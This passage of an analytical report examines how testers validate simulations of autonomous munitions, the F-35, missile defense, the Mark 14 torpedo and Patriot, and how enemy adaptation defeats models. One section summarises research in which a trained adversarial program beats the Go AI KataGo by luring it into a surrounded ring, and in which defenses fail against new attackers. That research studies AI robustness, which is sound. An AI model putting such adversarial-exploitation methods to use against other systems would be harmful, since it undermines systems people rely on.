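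Looking for faults also uses up live trials that could have helped estimate the error rate. Suppose the munition's testers run ten of their thirty live trials in conditions that a search has flagged, which occur in one engagement in 1,000. They draw the other twenty at random from all remaining conditions and see no errors. The upper bound on the error rate in the remaining conditions is then 13.9%, compared with 9.5% for thirty random trials without an error. Even if the munition fails every time in the flagged conditions, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

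The ten trials may still be the better choice if they expose a fault engineers can fix. Zhao and colleagues found that for self-driving cars, neither testing chosen scenarios nor driving ordinary miles was always better. Testers should decide before the first shot which trials are meant to find faults and which to estimate the failure rate, and record the two groups separately.

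## Validating simulators for combat that cannot be staged in peacetime

Testers can check one simulated failure by parking a real bus behind a real tree, but they lack the targets and airspace to stage a raid by a hundred missiles. For conditions like this, they have to draw the referent from measurements of the separate parts, a smaller staged version, intelligence about enemy equipment, or the records of a war if one occurs.

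A smaller version of the battle may not show effects that matter only at full scale. Suppose a group of loitering munitions shares one radio channel. Each transmits 1% of the time, at random moments, and a message is lost if another munition is transmitting at the same time.

| Munitions in the air | Messages lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 63% |

A simulator that leaves out these collisions is off by three percentage points in a trial with four munitions, and testers may blame ordinary interference for the missing messages. With a hundred munitions, it is off by 63 points. Engineers who thought of the problem could calculate the loss without flying anything, so the danger comes from effects that nobody thought to calculate and that are too weak to notice in a small trial.

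### The F-35 and the Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 fighter had to complete initial operational testing before the Pentagon could approve full-rate production, and part of that testing called for modern air defenses in wartime numbers. The ranges had some equipment for this, including 16 emulators that imitate modern air defense radar signals. *Joint Simulation Environment* (Smith, 2018), a Navy presentation, argued that testers could no longer scale up the results of fights between a few aircraft to predict a theater-wide war. In 2020, DOT&E called the Joint Simulation Environment the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, short of actual combat against a near-peer adversary.

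In the JSE, at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, pilots sit in cockpits inside projection domes and fly a digital model of the aircraft called F-35 In-A-Box. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, supplied that model, and a government team built most of the rest. Smith's design included thousands of aircraft, ships, vehicles and soldiers, as well as 17 high-fidelity models of surface-to-air missiles. American intelligence centers provided models of enemy radars and weapons. Subject-matter experts wrote the enemy forces' default behavior, which users could change without reprogramming. The referents were therefore largely intelligence for enemy equipment and expert judgment for enemy behavior.

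The team had flight data for the F-35 itself. Georgia Tech's applied research institute developed tools to compare flight tests with the JSE's less noisy output (GTRI, 2022). Its researchers compared individual aircraft systems and sensor fusion, the software that combines what the sensors detect. The team then checked whether the models worked correctly together. For example, even if a radar model and a missile model are each accurate, the simulation might pass the target's position from one to the other two seconds late.

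The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) warned in 2020 that without open-air data the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) could give misleading results to the military and Congress. But the open-air data came from ranges without dense modern defenses. Testers could use the data to check whether a simulated F-35 detected a radar at the right distance, but not how it would fare against dozens of radars and missile batteries working together.

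The work took far longer than planned. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2021 annual report, the program office moved the project from Lockheed Martin to the government team in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. The schedule then slipped nearly a year every year for six years because the team had underestimated the work of integrating and accrediting such a complex simulation. An independent review in May 2021 concluded that the project needed more money and staff. DOT&E reported that by October 2022 the accreditation authority rated 74% of the validation packages for individual components as likely to pass, but the team was still checking how the models interacted.

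In late 2022 the F-35's operational testers recommended an approach that AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test center, called "non-traditional." The testers joined the validation team for the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) and also took over the JSE's overall management. AFOTEC credits this with speeding up accreditation, and testers can probably set better priorities because they know what a test needs. But the change also weakened the usual separation between the people who prepare a simulation and the people who decide whether to trust it.

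The executive committee for the F-35's operational testing accredited the JSE "with limitations" on September 1, 2023. According to DOT&E, 65 known deficiencies remained, including some in the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace and the models of threats and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the steps taken to limit the effects of these deficiencies, judged that the testing would be adequate and let it proceed.

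Pilots finished the 64 JSE trials on September 21. They defended against cruise missiles in 22 trials and against enemy aircraft in 11. The other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defenses. Schmidt (2024), then the director of DOT&E, told a House subcommittee that the full evaluation also included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events. The JSE trials therefore made up 64 of the 153 mission trials, or 42%.

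The JSE let testers simulate more realistic numbers of enemies but not run many trials, because each trial needs pilots and runs in real time. Even if the simulation were perfect and all 31 attack trials had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 9.2%, about the same as for thirty live shots. To count rare errors in dense combat, testers would need a faster simulation without human pilots, and they would have to show that its simulated pilots behave like real ones.

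The results also came late. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) reported that manufacturers had already built more than 900 F-35s, all officially in low-rate production. If the trials had exposed a serious fault, the services would have had to repair hundreds of aircraft or accept the fault. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

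Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the JSE was. DOT&E put its findings on the F-35's effectiveness in a classified report. The advocacy group POGO obtained a redacted copy, and its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* notes that the redactions hide the overall conclusions. General Mark Kelly, who led the Air Force's combat command at the time, told reporters that the JSE had proved very accurate, but the public has no comparison of simulated and actual flights to support that.

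The Air Force and Navy now run the JSE together, use it for training as well as testing, and are extending it to other aircraft and more sites, including Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Before testers can use it to evaluate newer F-35 software, engineers must install and validate a matching aircraft model. In its 2024 report, DOT&E expected accreditation of that model in fiscal year 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gave early fiscal year 2027 for Patuxent River and the end of that fiscal year for both sites. The program had contracted for only one more aircraft model beyond the release due in 2026, which DOT&E called "unacceptable". The program office plans to order more as its upgrade plans mature. Without a matching model for each software version, testers could be left with a simulation validated only for software that the services no longer fly.

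### Missile defense models

American missile defense links radars, satellites, command centers and several kinds of interceptor. Flight tests use only a few targets at once, so testers need simulation to estimate what would happen in a large raid. In October 2023, a Navy ship engaged two ballistic missiles and two cruise missile drones together. According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 chapter, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, this was the largest test of its kind in the Indo-Pacific region up to then.

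DOT&E listed the same five main challenges in 2024 and 2025. One was the need to test against realistic and emerging threats. Another was the need for an adequate, accredited set of linked models whose limitations testers understand. In 2024, DOT&E judged the existing models inadequate for operational assessments.

| Part of the simulation | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Radars, interceptors and other defensive equipment | Over 90% of the models accredited for ground tests in 2024 | Accredited models of the rest |
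| Newer enemy missiles | Models unaccredited in 2024 | Faster modeling, because enemies develop missiles faster than engineers model them |
| Debris after an intercept | Models unaccredited in 2024 and still not validated in 2025 | Intercepts of targets with realistic payloads |
| Patriot | No accredited model for system-wide tests in 2024 or 2025 | Enough validation evidence from the Army, or a different model |
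| Digital simulation of the whole system | Unfunded since fiscal year 2024 | Money to finish it |

Even with a figure of 90%, one bad model can spoil a prediction that also depends on good ones. When an interceptor destroys a missile, the pieces keep moving, and a radar may have to find the next warhead among them. If the debris model is wrong, the simulation could predict the first intercept of a raid correctly but the fifth one badly. To fix the model, engineers need to know how a realistic enemy missile breaks apart, which they cannot learn from more radar data.

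Flight tests could supply some of the missing data, but DOT&E reported that the Missile Defense Agency often designs them to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce realistic combat. Tests of some weapons are also rare. THAAD, which intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, last fired an interceptor in a flight test in fiscal year 2019. The agency canceled a later test because real-world events had tied up units and equipment, and the next is due in fiscal year 2027.

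DOT&E has rejected results from unaccredited models. In November 2023 the Army evaluated a new air defense radar in a three-day simulated air battle, using a simulation without the accreditation that the approved test plan required. DOT&E concluded that the event was inadequate for assessing the radar's performance.

In February 2025, Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reported that DOT&E objected to the Missile Defense Agency's decision to stop funding an all-digital simulation of the missile defense system. The agency tests much of the system in real time with actual hardware in the loop, and it has struggled to keep that setup running as the models grow more complex. It was developing the digital simulation to complement those tests, but withdrew the money in fiscal year 2024. DOT&E maintains that nobody can fully assess the system's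 effectiveness without such a tool. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal year 2025 reported that the agency had not restored the funding.

DOT&E does not give its reasons in either chapter. One reasonable argument for waiting is that a simulation of the whole system would rely on the unvalidated debris, threat and Patriot models, so the agency might do better to fix those first. But engineers could also use an imperfect version to find out which weak model affects the results most, though they would have to treat its estimates of effectiveness as provisional.

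### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's keel, often went off early or not at all. Its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a hull squarely. Torpedoes were expensive, so in peacetime the Navy fired them with water-filled practice heads. It had fired a live warhead with an early magnetic exploder at a ship only twice, in 1926, and one of those shots failed.

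The depth fault came partly from the position of a pressure sensor. Water rushing past the sensor lowered the pressure it measured, so the torpedo ran too deep. Engineers checked the running depth with a recorder that had the same flaw, so the two instruments agreed. The practice heads were also lighter than real warheads. In June 1942, submariners in Australia revealed the error by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the depth of the holes.

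A good simulation of the water flow could have predicted this fault, since the physics was already well known. But if engineers had validated the simulation against the faulty recorder, they would have found that the two disagreed by ten feet, and might have introduced an error into the simulation by adjusting it to match. The net was a better referent because it did not measure pressure.

The contact exploder was an easier problem. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired nine torpedoes from an almost ideal position at a stopped Japanese ship, and all were duds. The Navy then used a crane to drop warheads without explosives onto a steel plate, and about seven in ten exploders failed when they hit squarely. The sudden stop created so much friction that the firing pin moved too slowly. A mechanical simulation or the same drop test could have exposed the fault before the war.

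Simulation would have helped less with the magnetic exploder. Earth's magnetic field varies by location, and each ship disturbs it differently. Engineers could have simulated the exploder in different waters and found that it was sensitive to these differences. But to predict how often it would fail in combat, they would have needed magnetic measurements of many ships, including enemy ones.

The faults also masked one another. While torpedoes ran too deep, crews could blame misses on depth, and the magnetic exploder's problems became clearer only after the depth was corrected. The contact exploder's failures became obvious after Admiral Nimitz ordered the magnetic one disabled in June 1943. Throughout, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance tended to blame the crews. Better simulation could not have made officials believe the crews' reports, and an inaccurate simulation might have given them another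 reason to doubt those reports.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On March 23, a battery destroyed a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Patriot could engage targets automatically while operators supervised, so these cases resemble what the commander fears from an autonomous munition.

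A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units. That gave even a very unlikely error many chances to happen. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. By the zero-failure rule, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a shootdown to show that the rate was below one in 20,000, far more than any exercise could provide.

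Better simulation could probably have exposed the error in the Tornado case. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered many missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's. Engineers could have fed thousands of recorded flight paths of friendly aircraft into the classification software and counted how many it labeled as missiles. This test would have needed no live shots and no model of Iraqi behavior.

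The false ballistic missile is a harder case. Analysts have suggested that interference among several Patriot radars operating close together contributed to it. A simulation with one radar could not have reproduced that interference, and one with several radars could have done so only if its builders had modeled it.

Other causes depended on facts that no simulation could supply. The British board thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked full communications with other units. Testers can simulate an aircraft that sends no identification signal approaching an isolated battery, but they cannot use the simulation to calculate how often both conditions will occur together in war. According to the task force, the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, so the military needed to act on the evidence it had.

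The designers had also prepared for a different war, one with heavy missile attacks, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. With the same flights and 900 real missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. Operators who had trained only for the larger attack would have had good reason to trust the system, but that trust was dangerous in the actual war. Testers could have simulated a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, but someone would have had to request that scenario.

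### Using combat data afterward

Combat eventually provides some of the data that test ranges cannot. In April 2024, American destroyers used the SM-3 interceptor in combat for the first time, against Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel. In 2025, Patriot units in Qatar faced a salvo of Iranian missiles, and DOT&E concluded that the units had shown some capability against a raid. The Missile Defense Agency analyzed such events extensively that year. DOT&E called the work "highly valuable" for assessing performance, improving software and deciding what to add to future tests.

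To validate a simulation against a past battle, analysts reconstruct the positions of the weapons, the timing of the attack, the weather and the software versions in use. They then run the simulation many times and check whether the real outcome falls within the range of simulated results. Ideally, the people running it do not know the outcome beforehand, and engineers have not already used the battle to adjust the simulation.

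Suppose a simulator gives defenders a 90% chance of stopping each missile in a raid of 20, but in the real raid they stop only 14. If the intercepts were independent, a result that bad would happen only about 1% of the time, which would be strong evidence against the simulator. But if all six missiles got through while one radar was restarting, they should be counted as a single failure. Analysts would learn that the simulator should include radar restarts, but not how often restarts happen.

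Combat data often lack reliable *ground truth*, meaning an independent record of what happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded in more than 70% of its engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether the rest had succeeded or failed. The same problem arises with a munition that strikes behind enemy lines, because it destroys its own sensors and may leave a wreck that nobody can inspect.

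Combat recordings can also be unrepresentative. Suppose an army fires 1,000 munitions, 200 of them under jamming. The error rate is 1% without jamming and 10% with it, or 2.8% overall. Jamming also cuts the video link, so the army receives recordings from 90% of the unjammed munitions but only 20% of the jammed ones. The error rate among the recorded engagements would be about 1.5%, roughly half the true rate. A simulator that left out most of the effects of jamming could match the recordings well.

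Analysts also need records of the munition's decisions not to attack. If it stores images only when it attacks, analysts can count the buses it hit but not the buses it correctly ignored, so they cannot calculate how often it mistakes a bus for a truck.

Combat data may be out of date by the time analysts finish studying them. The Missile Defense Agency has updated THAAD's software in response to real-world events, and DOT&E wants operational tests of the updates. Data from before an update describe the old version, and the enemy may have since changed its weapons or tactics. Analysts can still use data from old battles to check the parts of the simulation that represent things that haven't changed, such as how a missile's flight path depends on its speed and the air around it.

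Testers sometimes cannot get combat data that already exist. Patriot has defended Ukraine against Russian attacks, but DOT&E reported that it had no access to the Army's data on how well the system performed there. The Pentagon could fix that by ordering the Army to share the data. An order cannot recover data that were never recorded, so a munition's designers would have to decide before a war which images and decisions it should transmit before impact.

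## Why adversary behavior is the hardest part to simulate

Before a war, testers have to predict what the enemy will do, and they usually have less evidence for that than for anything else in the simulation. They can measure how dust affects a munition's seeker because dust does not react to the munition, but an enemy who starts losing trucks to it will look for ways to protect the others.

### Four layers of a threat model

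It helps to divide a threat model into layers, because testers have good evidence for some of them and almost none for others.

| Layer | In the munition's simulation | Evidence before a war | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | How an enemy truck looks in infrared | Captured trucks, photographs, sensor recordings | Compare real and simulated images of the same truck |
| Equipment performance | How far an enemy jammer reaches | Technical intelligence, captured jammers | Fly the munition against a real jammer or a copy |
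| Tactics | Whether trucks travel alone or among buses | Manuals, observed exercises, earlier wars | Try to reproduce earlier battles |
| Adaptation | What the enemy changes after losing trucks to the munition | Reactions to similar weapons | No direct check until the enemy has faced the munition |

Physical signature is the easiest layer to check. DOT&E wants test ranges to have enough movable copies of enemy vehicles, with the right reflectivity and coatings, and with the camouflage and decoys that enemy operators typically use. But camouflage depends partly on tactics. A crew can cover a truck with branches in minutes, and an accurate model of the bare truck will not predict how the covered truck appears to the seeker.

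Testers can also check equipment performance fairly well if they can get the equipment. *A Two-Phased Approach to Model Validation* (Born, 1994) describes a method in which analysts first compare each component of a model with technical intelligence, then compare the whole model with data from operational flights. The tests address specific questions, such as how well the model predicts target detection and tracking. But if the radar on the range is a copy built from the same intelligence, the flights cannot reveal an error in that intelligence. Armed forces also keep some radar and jamming modes secret until a war starts, so even a captured radar may behave differently in combat.

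Tactics are harder because they depend on people. The National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) concluded that researchers were a long way from a general-purpose model of a person or a military unit that would be useful in any simulation. Software has improved a lot since then, but data on how a particular enemy decides are still scarce. According to *Sources of Unresolvable Uncertainties in Weakly Predictive Distributed Virtual Environments* (Millar, Blake and colleagues, 2016), traditional simulations often represent human behavior with random draws from a known distribution. For example, a simulated convoy might have a 10% chance of leaving the road when its drivers hear a drone, but this method works only if someone knows the real probability.

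History is one possible source of evidence about how adversaries behave. The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) argues that a combat model is valid only when it consistently reproduces who succeeded, how many each side lost and how fast the forces advanced in a number of past battles. Past battles have an advantage over exercises because the people in them were really trying to survive. But a model can get total losses right for the wrong reasons, and none of those battles included the munition.

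Testers often fall back on expert review, though the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) warned that a model and its reviewers may share the same unverified assumptions. The same work shows how much people can change a result. The launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile ran for 89 hours between mission failures in the last listed test without soldiers, and 32 hours in the operational test, where soldiers handled it as they would in the field. Testers could discover this difference because they could bring in American soldiers, which they cannot do with enemy soldiers.

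### Which systems permit predictive validation

Hodges and Dewar's 1992 RAND report, *Is it you or your model talking?*, sets four conditions that a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model's predictions about it. Unlike the munition's flight, the enemy's response to the munition does not meet them.

| Condition | The munition's flight | The enemy's response to the munition |
|---|---|---|
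| People can observe and measure it | Yes, with cameras and radar | Only after the enemy has faced the munition |
| Its structure stays constant over time | Yes, the physics does not change | No, it changes as the enemy learns |
| It stays constant when conditions outside the model vary | Mostly | No, a new commander or a fuel shortage could change it |
| Testers can collect ample data | Yes, from many unarmed flights | No, each war happens once |

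Better intelligence would help simulate an enemy's current tactics more than its adaptation to a new munition. A spy might obtain the enemy's entire plan for moving trucks, but the plan would not cover a munition the enemy had never seen, because the enemy would not yet have decided how to respond to it.

A model that fails these conditions can still be useful. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) called the central models of combat almost entirely unvalidated and expected that most could never be adequately validated, but identified several legitimate uses for them. One is to argue from a favorable case, in which testers simulate an enemy who makes the munition's task easier than any real enemy would. If the munition still attacks too many buses, a more realistic enemy would only make the result worse. This argument can show only that a munition is not good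 enough.

Millar and colleagues use a related distinction between strongly and weakly predictive simulations, taken from a 1996 study by Dewar and others. A strongly predictive simulation has a record of accurate forecasts. A weakly predictive one captures some of the real system but leaves moderate to high uncertainty, so researchers can use it to form hypotheses but should not overstate its forecasts. The same simulator could strongly predict where the munition lands but only weakly predict how often it will meet a disguised truck.

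American rules address the problem but do not explain how to solve it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that autonomous weapons will work against adversaries who adapt. The department's Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled weapons to include attacks on the AI itself, such as deceptive inputs and corrupted training data. The manual's paragraph on simulation directs validation toward the weapon's performance and surroundings but does not mention the adversary. The Defense Intelligence Agency still has the final say on models of foreign forces, so the omission is not an exemption. But a program short of time might spend most of its validation budget on the seeker and the weather, because data on them are easier to get.

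### When the enemy chooses the odds

The failure rate over a whole war is a weighted average. If w is the share of engagements in which the enemy uses a tactic, and p is the munition's failure rate against that tactic, then

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose the enemy has three ways of moving trucks, and a failure means that the munition attacks a bus:

| Enemy tactic | Share of engagements | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
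|---|---|---|---|
| Open road: trucks travel alone | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Tree cover: trucks keep to wooded roads | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Disguise: trucks look like buses and travel among them | 1% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| All engagements | 100% | | 0.00068 |

The average is 0.00068, or about one in 1,500. If the enemy always uses disguise, the rate rises to 0.05, or one in 20, which is over 70 times higher, even though the munition and the simulator are the same.

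Disguise accounts for about three-quarters of the overall failure rate even though the enemy is assumed to use it in only 1% of engagements. If the true share is 2%, the overall rate rises to about 0.0012. Testers might spend years measuring the three failure rates and still get the overall rate wrong by that much because an analyst's guess about how often the enemy uses disguise was off by one percentage point.

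The 5% rate is the highest possible for these three tactics, but it may be a poor forecast. The enemy wants to save trucks and may not care how often the munition attacks buses. Disguise also takes labor and could slow a convoy, so the enemy might use it only on the most dangerous roads. The average could be a reasonable guide for the first days of a war, before the enemy has learned much about the munition.

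Engineers on the munition's own side can make the problem worse. If disguised trucks keep escaping, they may retrain the seeker to attack vehicles that look more like buses. That could raise the failure rate under every tactic, including on open roads where the enemy has disguised nothing.

### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS, worked in Ukraine until Russian forces responded. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 of these shells, which Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August. At those rates, the number of shells needed for each confirmed hit rose from about two to about 17.

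Other accounts agree, but they are probably not independent confirmation, because all the figures appear to come from the same Ukrainian research, whose raw data are not public. A Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited confidential Ukrainian assessments that the shells' success rate was below 10% before Ukraine's military stopped using them in 2023. New York Times reporters saw one of two confidential reports, and their article, *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine*, said that the weapons performed well at first and became less effective as Russian forces adapted.

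According to TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*, the evaluation relied on direct visual observation, so a hit that nobody saw would not count as confirmed. Observers may have seen less by summer, since jamming can also cut the video link from a drone watching the target, but this could not plausibly explain the whole drop. If the shells had kept hitting 55% of the time, observers in August would have had to miss about nine hits in ten. Chance is also a poor explanation, because with about 330 shells a month it would typically move the monthly rate by less than three percentage points. Changes in the targets or the firing range might explain part of the drop, and the published figures do not separate these from jamming.

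Suppose a shell hits 55% of the time without jamming and 5% of the time with it. A 6% average in August would then mean that Russian forces were jamming about 98% of the shells. A simulator with both hit rates exactly right could still have overestimated the August result by as much as 49 percentage points if its builders had assumed that jamming would stay rare. Engineers knew before the war that jamming could defeat GPS, but they had no reliable way to know how many jammers Russia would deploy, where it would put them or how soon.

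Each side can also respond to the other's response. *Jamming JDAM*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, explains how this might work for JDAMs, American bombs that also use satellite navigation. A receiver may be able to detect the direction of a jamming signal and block out that part of the sky, while still using satellites elsewhere. The enemy can then place several jammers around the target, so that the receiver has to block out too much of the sky to keep the minimum of four satellites it typically needs. A simulator validated only against a single jammer would give the right answer until the enemy added another.

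Averages can mislead even when the data are recent. RUSI's *Iskander* reports that Ukraine intercepted 14 of the 78 Iskander ballistic missiles that Russia launched between October 1 and 24, 2025, but six of the 11 launched on October 22. If every missile had the same chance of interception, independent of the others, Ukraine would do that well less than 1% of the time. RUSI found that Ukraine often intercepted either all the missiles in an attack or none, presumably because the missiles in one attack faced similar defenses. A simulator that gave every missile the average chance would predict a typical attack badly.

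### Go programs that lose to strange play

Experiments with the board game Go show how a determined opponent can find weaknesses that ordinary opponents never expose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

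The attacker played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it, but it beat KataGo by luring the program into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help. KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, but those games evidently did not prepare it for this attack.

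Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Some worked against known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker.

| Defense | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions based on the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Using a different kind of neural network | 78% |

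A defense that passes every test based on the old attack could still fail against a new one, which is a worry for weapons testers. For example, a seeker retrained on disguised trucks from last month's recordings may handle those disguises well but fail against the next one. Newer Go programs may resist such attacks better than the ones in these experiments.

An enemy army would probably learn more slowly than the attackers did against KataGo. The attackers could play as many games as they needed against an exact copy of the program, and Go has fixed rules that a computer simulates perfectly. An army might have only wreckage and a few videos of the munition. Even so, Russian forces greatly reduced Excalibur's accuracy within months, apparently without needing anything like the Go attackers' training.

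### Adding human or learned opponents

People can play the adaptive enemy in a simulation. In *Understanding the Air Force's Capability to Effectively Apply Advanced Distributed Simulation*, Kerchner, Friel and Lucas (1996) judged the behavior of human participants generally far more realistic and credible than that of software alone. But they noted that players need time to learn the simulator, may exploit its quirks, and complete few runs, which nobody can reproduce exactly.

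Human players may well think of a tactic that the programmers missed, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence that no such tactic exists. Suppose one capable team in ten would think of disguising trucks as buses. There is a 59% chance that five teams would all miss it, and testers would need 29 teams for a 95% chance that at least one would find it. The real enemy has many units trying to survive, and only one has to discover the tactic and tell the others.

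Players also need to know how the people they are imitating would act. Millar and colleagues consider it an unresolvable uncertainty when people do not know how they should act, and they are particularly concerned about this when the system under study does not exist yet. An American officer may know a foreign army's manuals well and still not know how its truck drivers would react to a new weapon.

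Learned opponents can search much faster. As in the Go experiments, testers can train enemy software against a fixed copy of the munition's software, rewarding the enemy software for getting trucks through. This resembles adaptive stress testing, except that the enemy software uses whatever works, however improbable it seems. It could try millions of combinations of routes, timing and decoys, and testers could then stage the most successful ones on a real road.

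The software can use only the moves that the simulator's builders gave it. If simulated trucks cannot carry false panels, the software will never learn to disguise a truck as a bus. Testers can discard a win that depends on a simulator error, but they have no similar way to notice a tactic the simulator does not allow.

People could invent tactics, and software could repeat and vary each one thousands of times. Kerchner and colleagues thought good analysis required techniques for combining people and software, but considered those techniques "quite immature" in 1996. Even a good combination would estimate only how well each tactic works, not how often a real enemy would use it.

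### Varying the threat and reporting the worst case

Testers can also simulate many possible enemies instead of trying to predict one. In its latest chapter on missile defense, DOT&E recommends "parametric threats", which have adjustable features so that testers can explore variations quickly. For the munition, testers might vary the number of jammers, their power and their distance from the road. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) allow that a model whose structure or data are uncertain may be valid only for exploratory analysis. Analysts would then use it to see how results change across many assumptions, rather than treat any single result as a forecast.

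This works well when the enemy's options differ mainly in degree. For example, it would have shown how Excalibur's accuracy depended on the strength and placement of jammers. It does not cover an enemy response that nobody built into the simulation as an adjustable setting.

Averaging the variants can also mislead. If testers give the three truck tactics equal weight, the average failure rate is 1.7%. If they then add seven slight variations on the open-road tactic, each with a failure rate of 0.01%, the average falls to about 0.5%. This makes the munition look more than three times safer even though the enemy has not changed.

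A very wide range of variants, like any very wide prediction, is also hard to prove wrong. The National Research Council describes a related mistake in testing the sensor-fuzed weapon, which attacks tanks. Air Force testers checked whether their simulation had given a high probability of damage to the parts that the weapon damaged. They did not check its predictions for the undamaged parts, so a simulation that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

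Testers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the highest failure rate over a declared list of tactics:

worst case = max(p₁, p₂, … , pₖ)

For the three truck tactics, the worst case is 5%, against disguise. Reporting the worst case is more honest than reporting one average because readers can see which tactic produces it and which tactics the testers considered. But it requires more live data. Thirty clean shots give an upper bound of 9.5% for the mix of tactics tested. If testers divide those shots evenly among three tactics, with ten clean shots against each, the upper bound on the worst case is 25.9%. With ten tactics and three clean shots against each, it is 63%.

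A program office that writes its own declared list of tactics has a reason to keep it short, because adding a tactic can raise the worst-case failure rate but never lower it. Intelligence analysts or an independent team of players should write the list instead, and testers should publish its date with the result. The list can also be too long. Some disguise will probably fool any seeker, so if officials required a low failure rate against every imaginable tactic, they might reject a munition that was safer than the artillery it would replace.

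Testers can make the result more useful by calculating how common a tactic must become before the munition exceeds its failure limit. Suppose a commander accepts one failure in 1,000 engagements, and the enemy uses only open roads and disguise. The munition stays within the limit as long as the enemy uses disguise in less than about 1.8% of engagements. Commanders could then watch for disguised trucks and ground the munition if the trucks become too common. This depends on reports arriving quickly, and on someone recognizing a disguise that fooled the seeker. This approach also doesn't cover tactics missing from the list.

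### Enemy weapons with unknown software

All of these methods become harder to use if the enemy's defenses are also autonomous. Suppose small interceptor drones travel with the trucks and decide for themselves when to attack the munition. Manuals and interviews with veterans would be poor guides to the drones' behavior, and observed exercises would show only how they reacted to other targets.

Software that testers write to stand in for the adversary's may have different weaknesses, even if it does the same job. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker unchanged against other strong Go programs, it won only a few percent of games. Similarly, a munition that reliably evades the stand-in drones may fail against the real ones.

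If engineers could extract the decision-making software from a captured enemy drone, they could run it thousands of times in the simulator, which they can never do with a human commander. If every drone ran the same software, one captured drone could represent the whole fleet. But the enemy could update that software overnight without visibly changing the drones, and testers might not learn that their model was out of date until the drones began to behave differently in combat.

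## How nuclear weapons are certified without explosive tests, and whether the method transfers

American nuclear weapons laboratories have had to certify their warheads without a full test since 1992. They use a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), in which engineers estimate how far each critical step in a warhead's operation is from failing and compare that margin with their uncertainty about it. QMU could serve as a template for testers of autonomous weapons, who are also short of live trials, but while it works well for a munition's motor, it is poorly suited to target recognition.

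### What the laboratories kept after 1992

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Congress then imposed a temporary moratorium, which later presidents continued voluntarily. The warheads still had to work, but their materials were aging and engineers had to replace parts. Rebuilding each warhead exactly as it was originally made, which some people proposed, proved impossible, partly for environmental reasons. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues reported this in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005), written for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government.

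The government instead set up a program called stockpile stewardship, which draws on four kinds of evidence:

- The archive of past tests. Most instruments recorded overall results, such as the energy released, and few tests took place near the point where a weapon would begin to fail.
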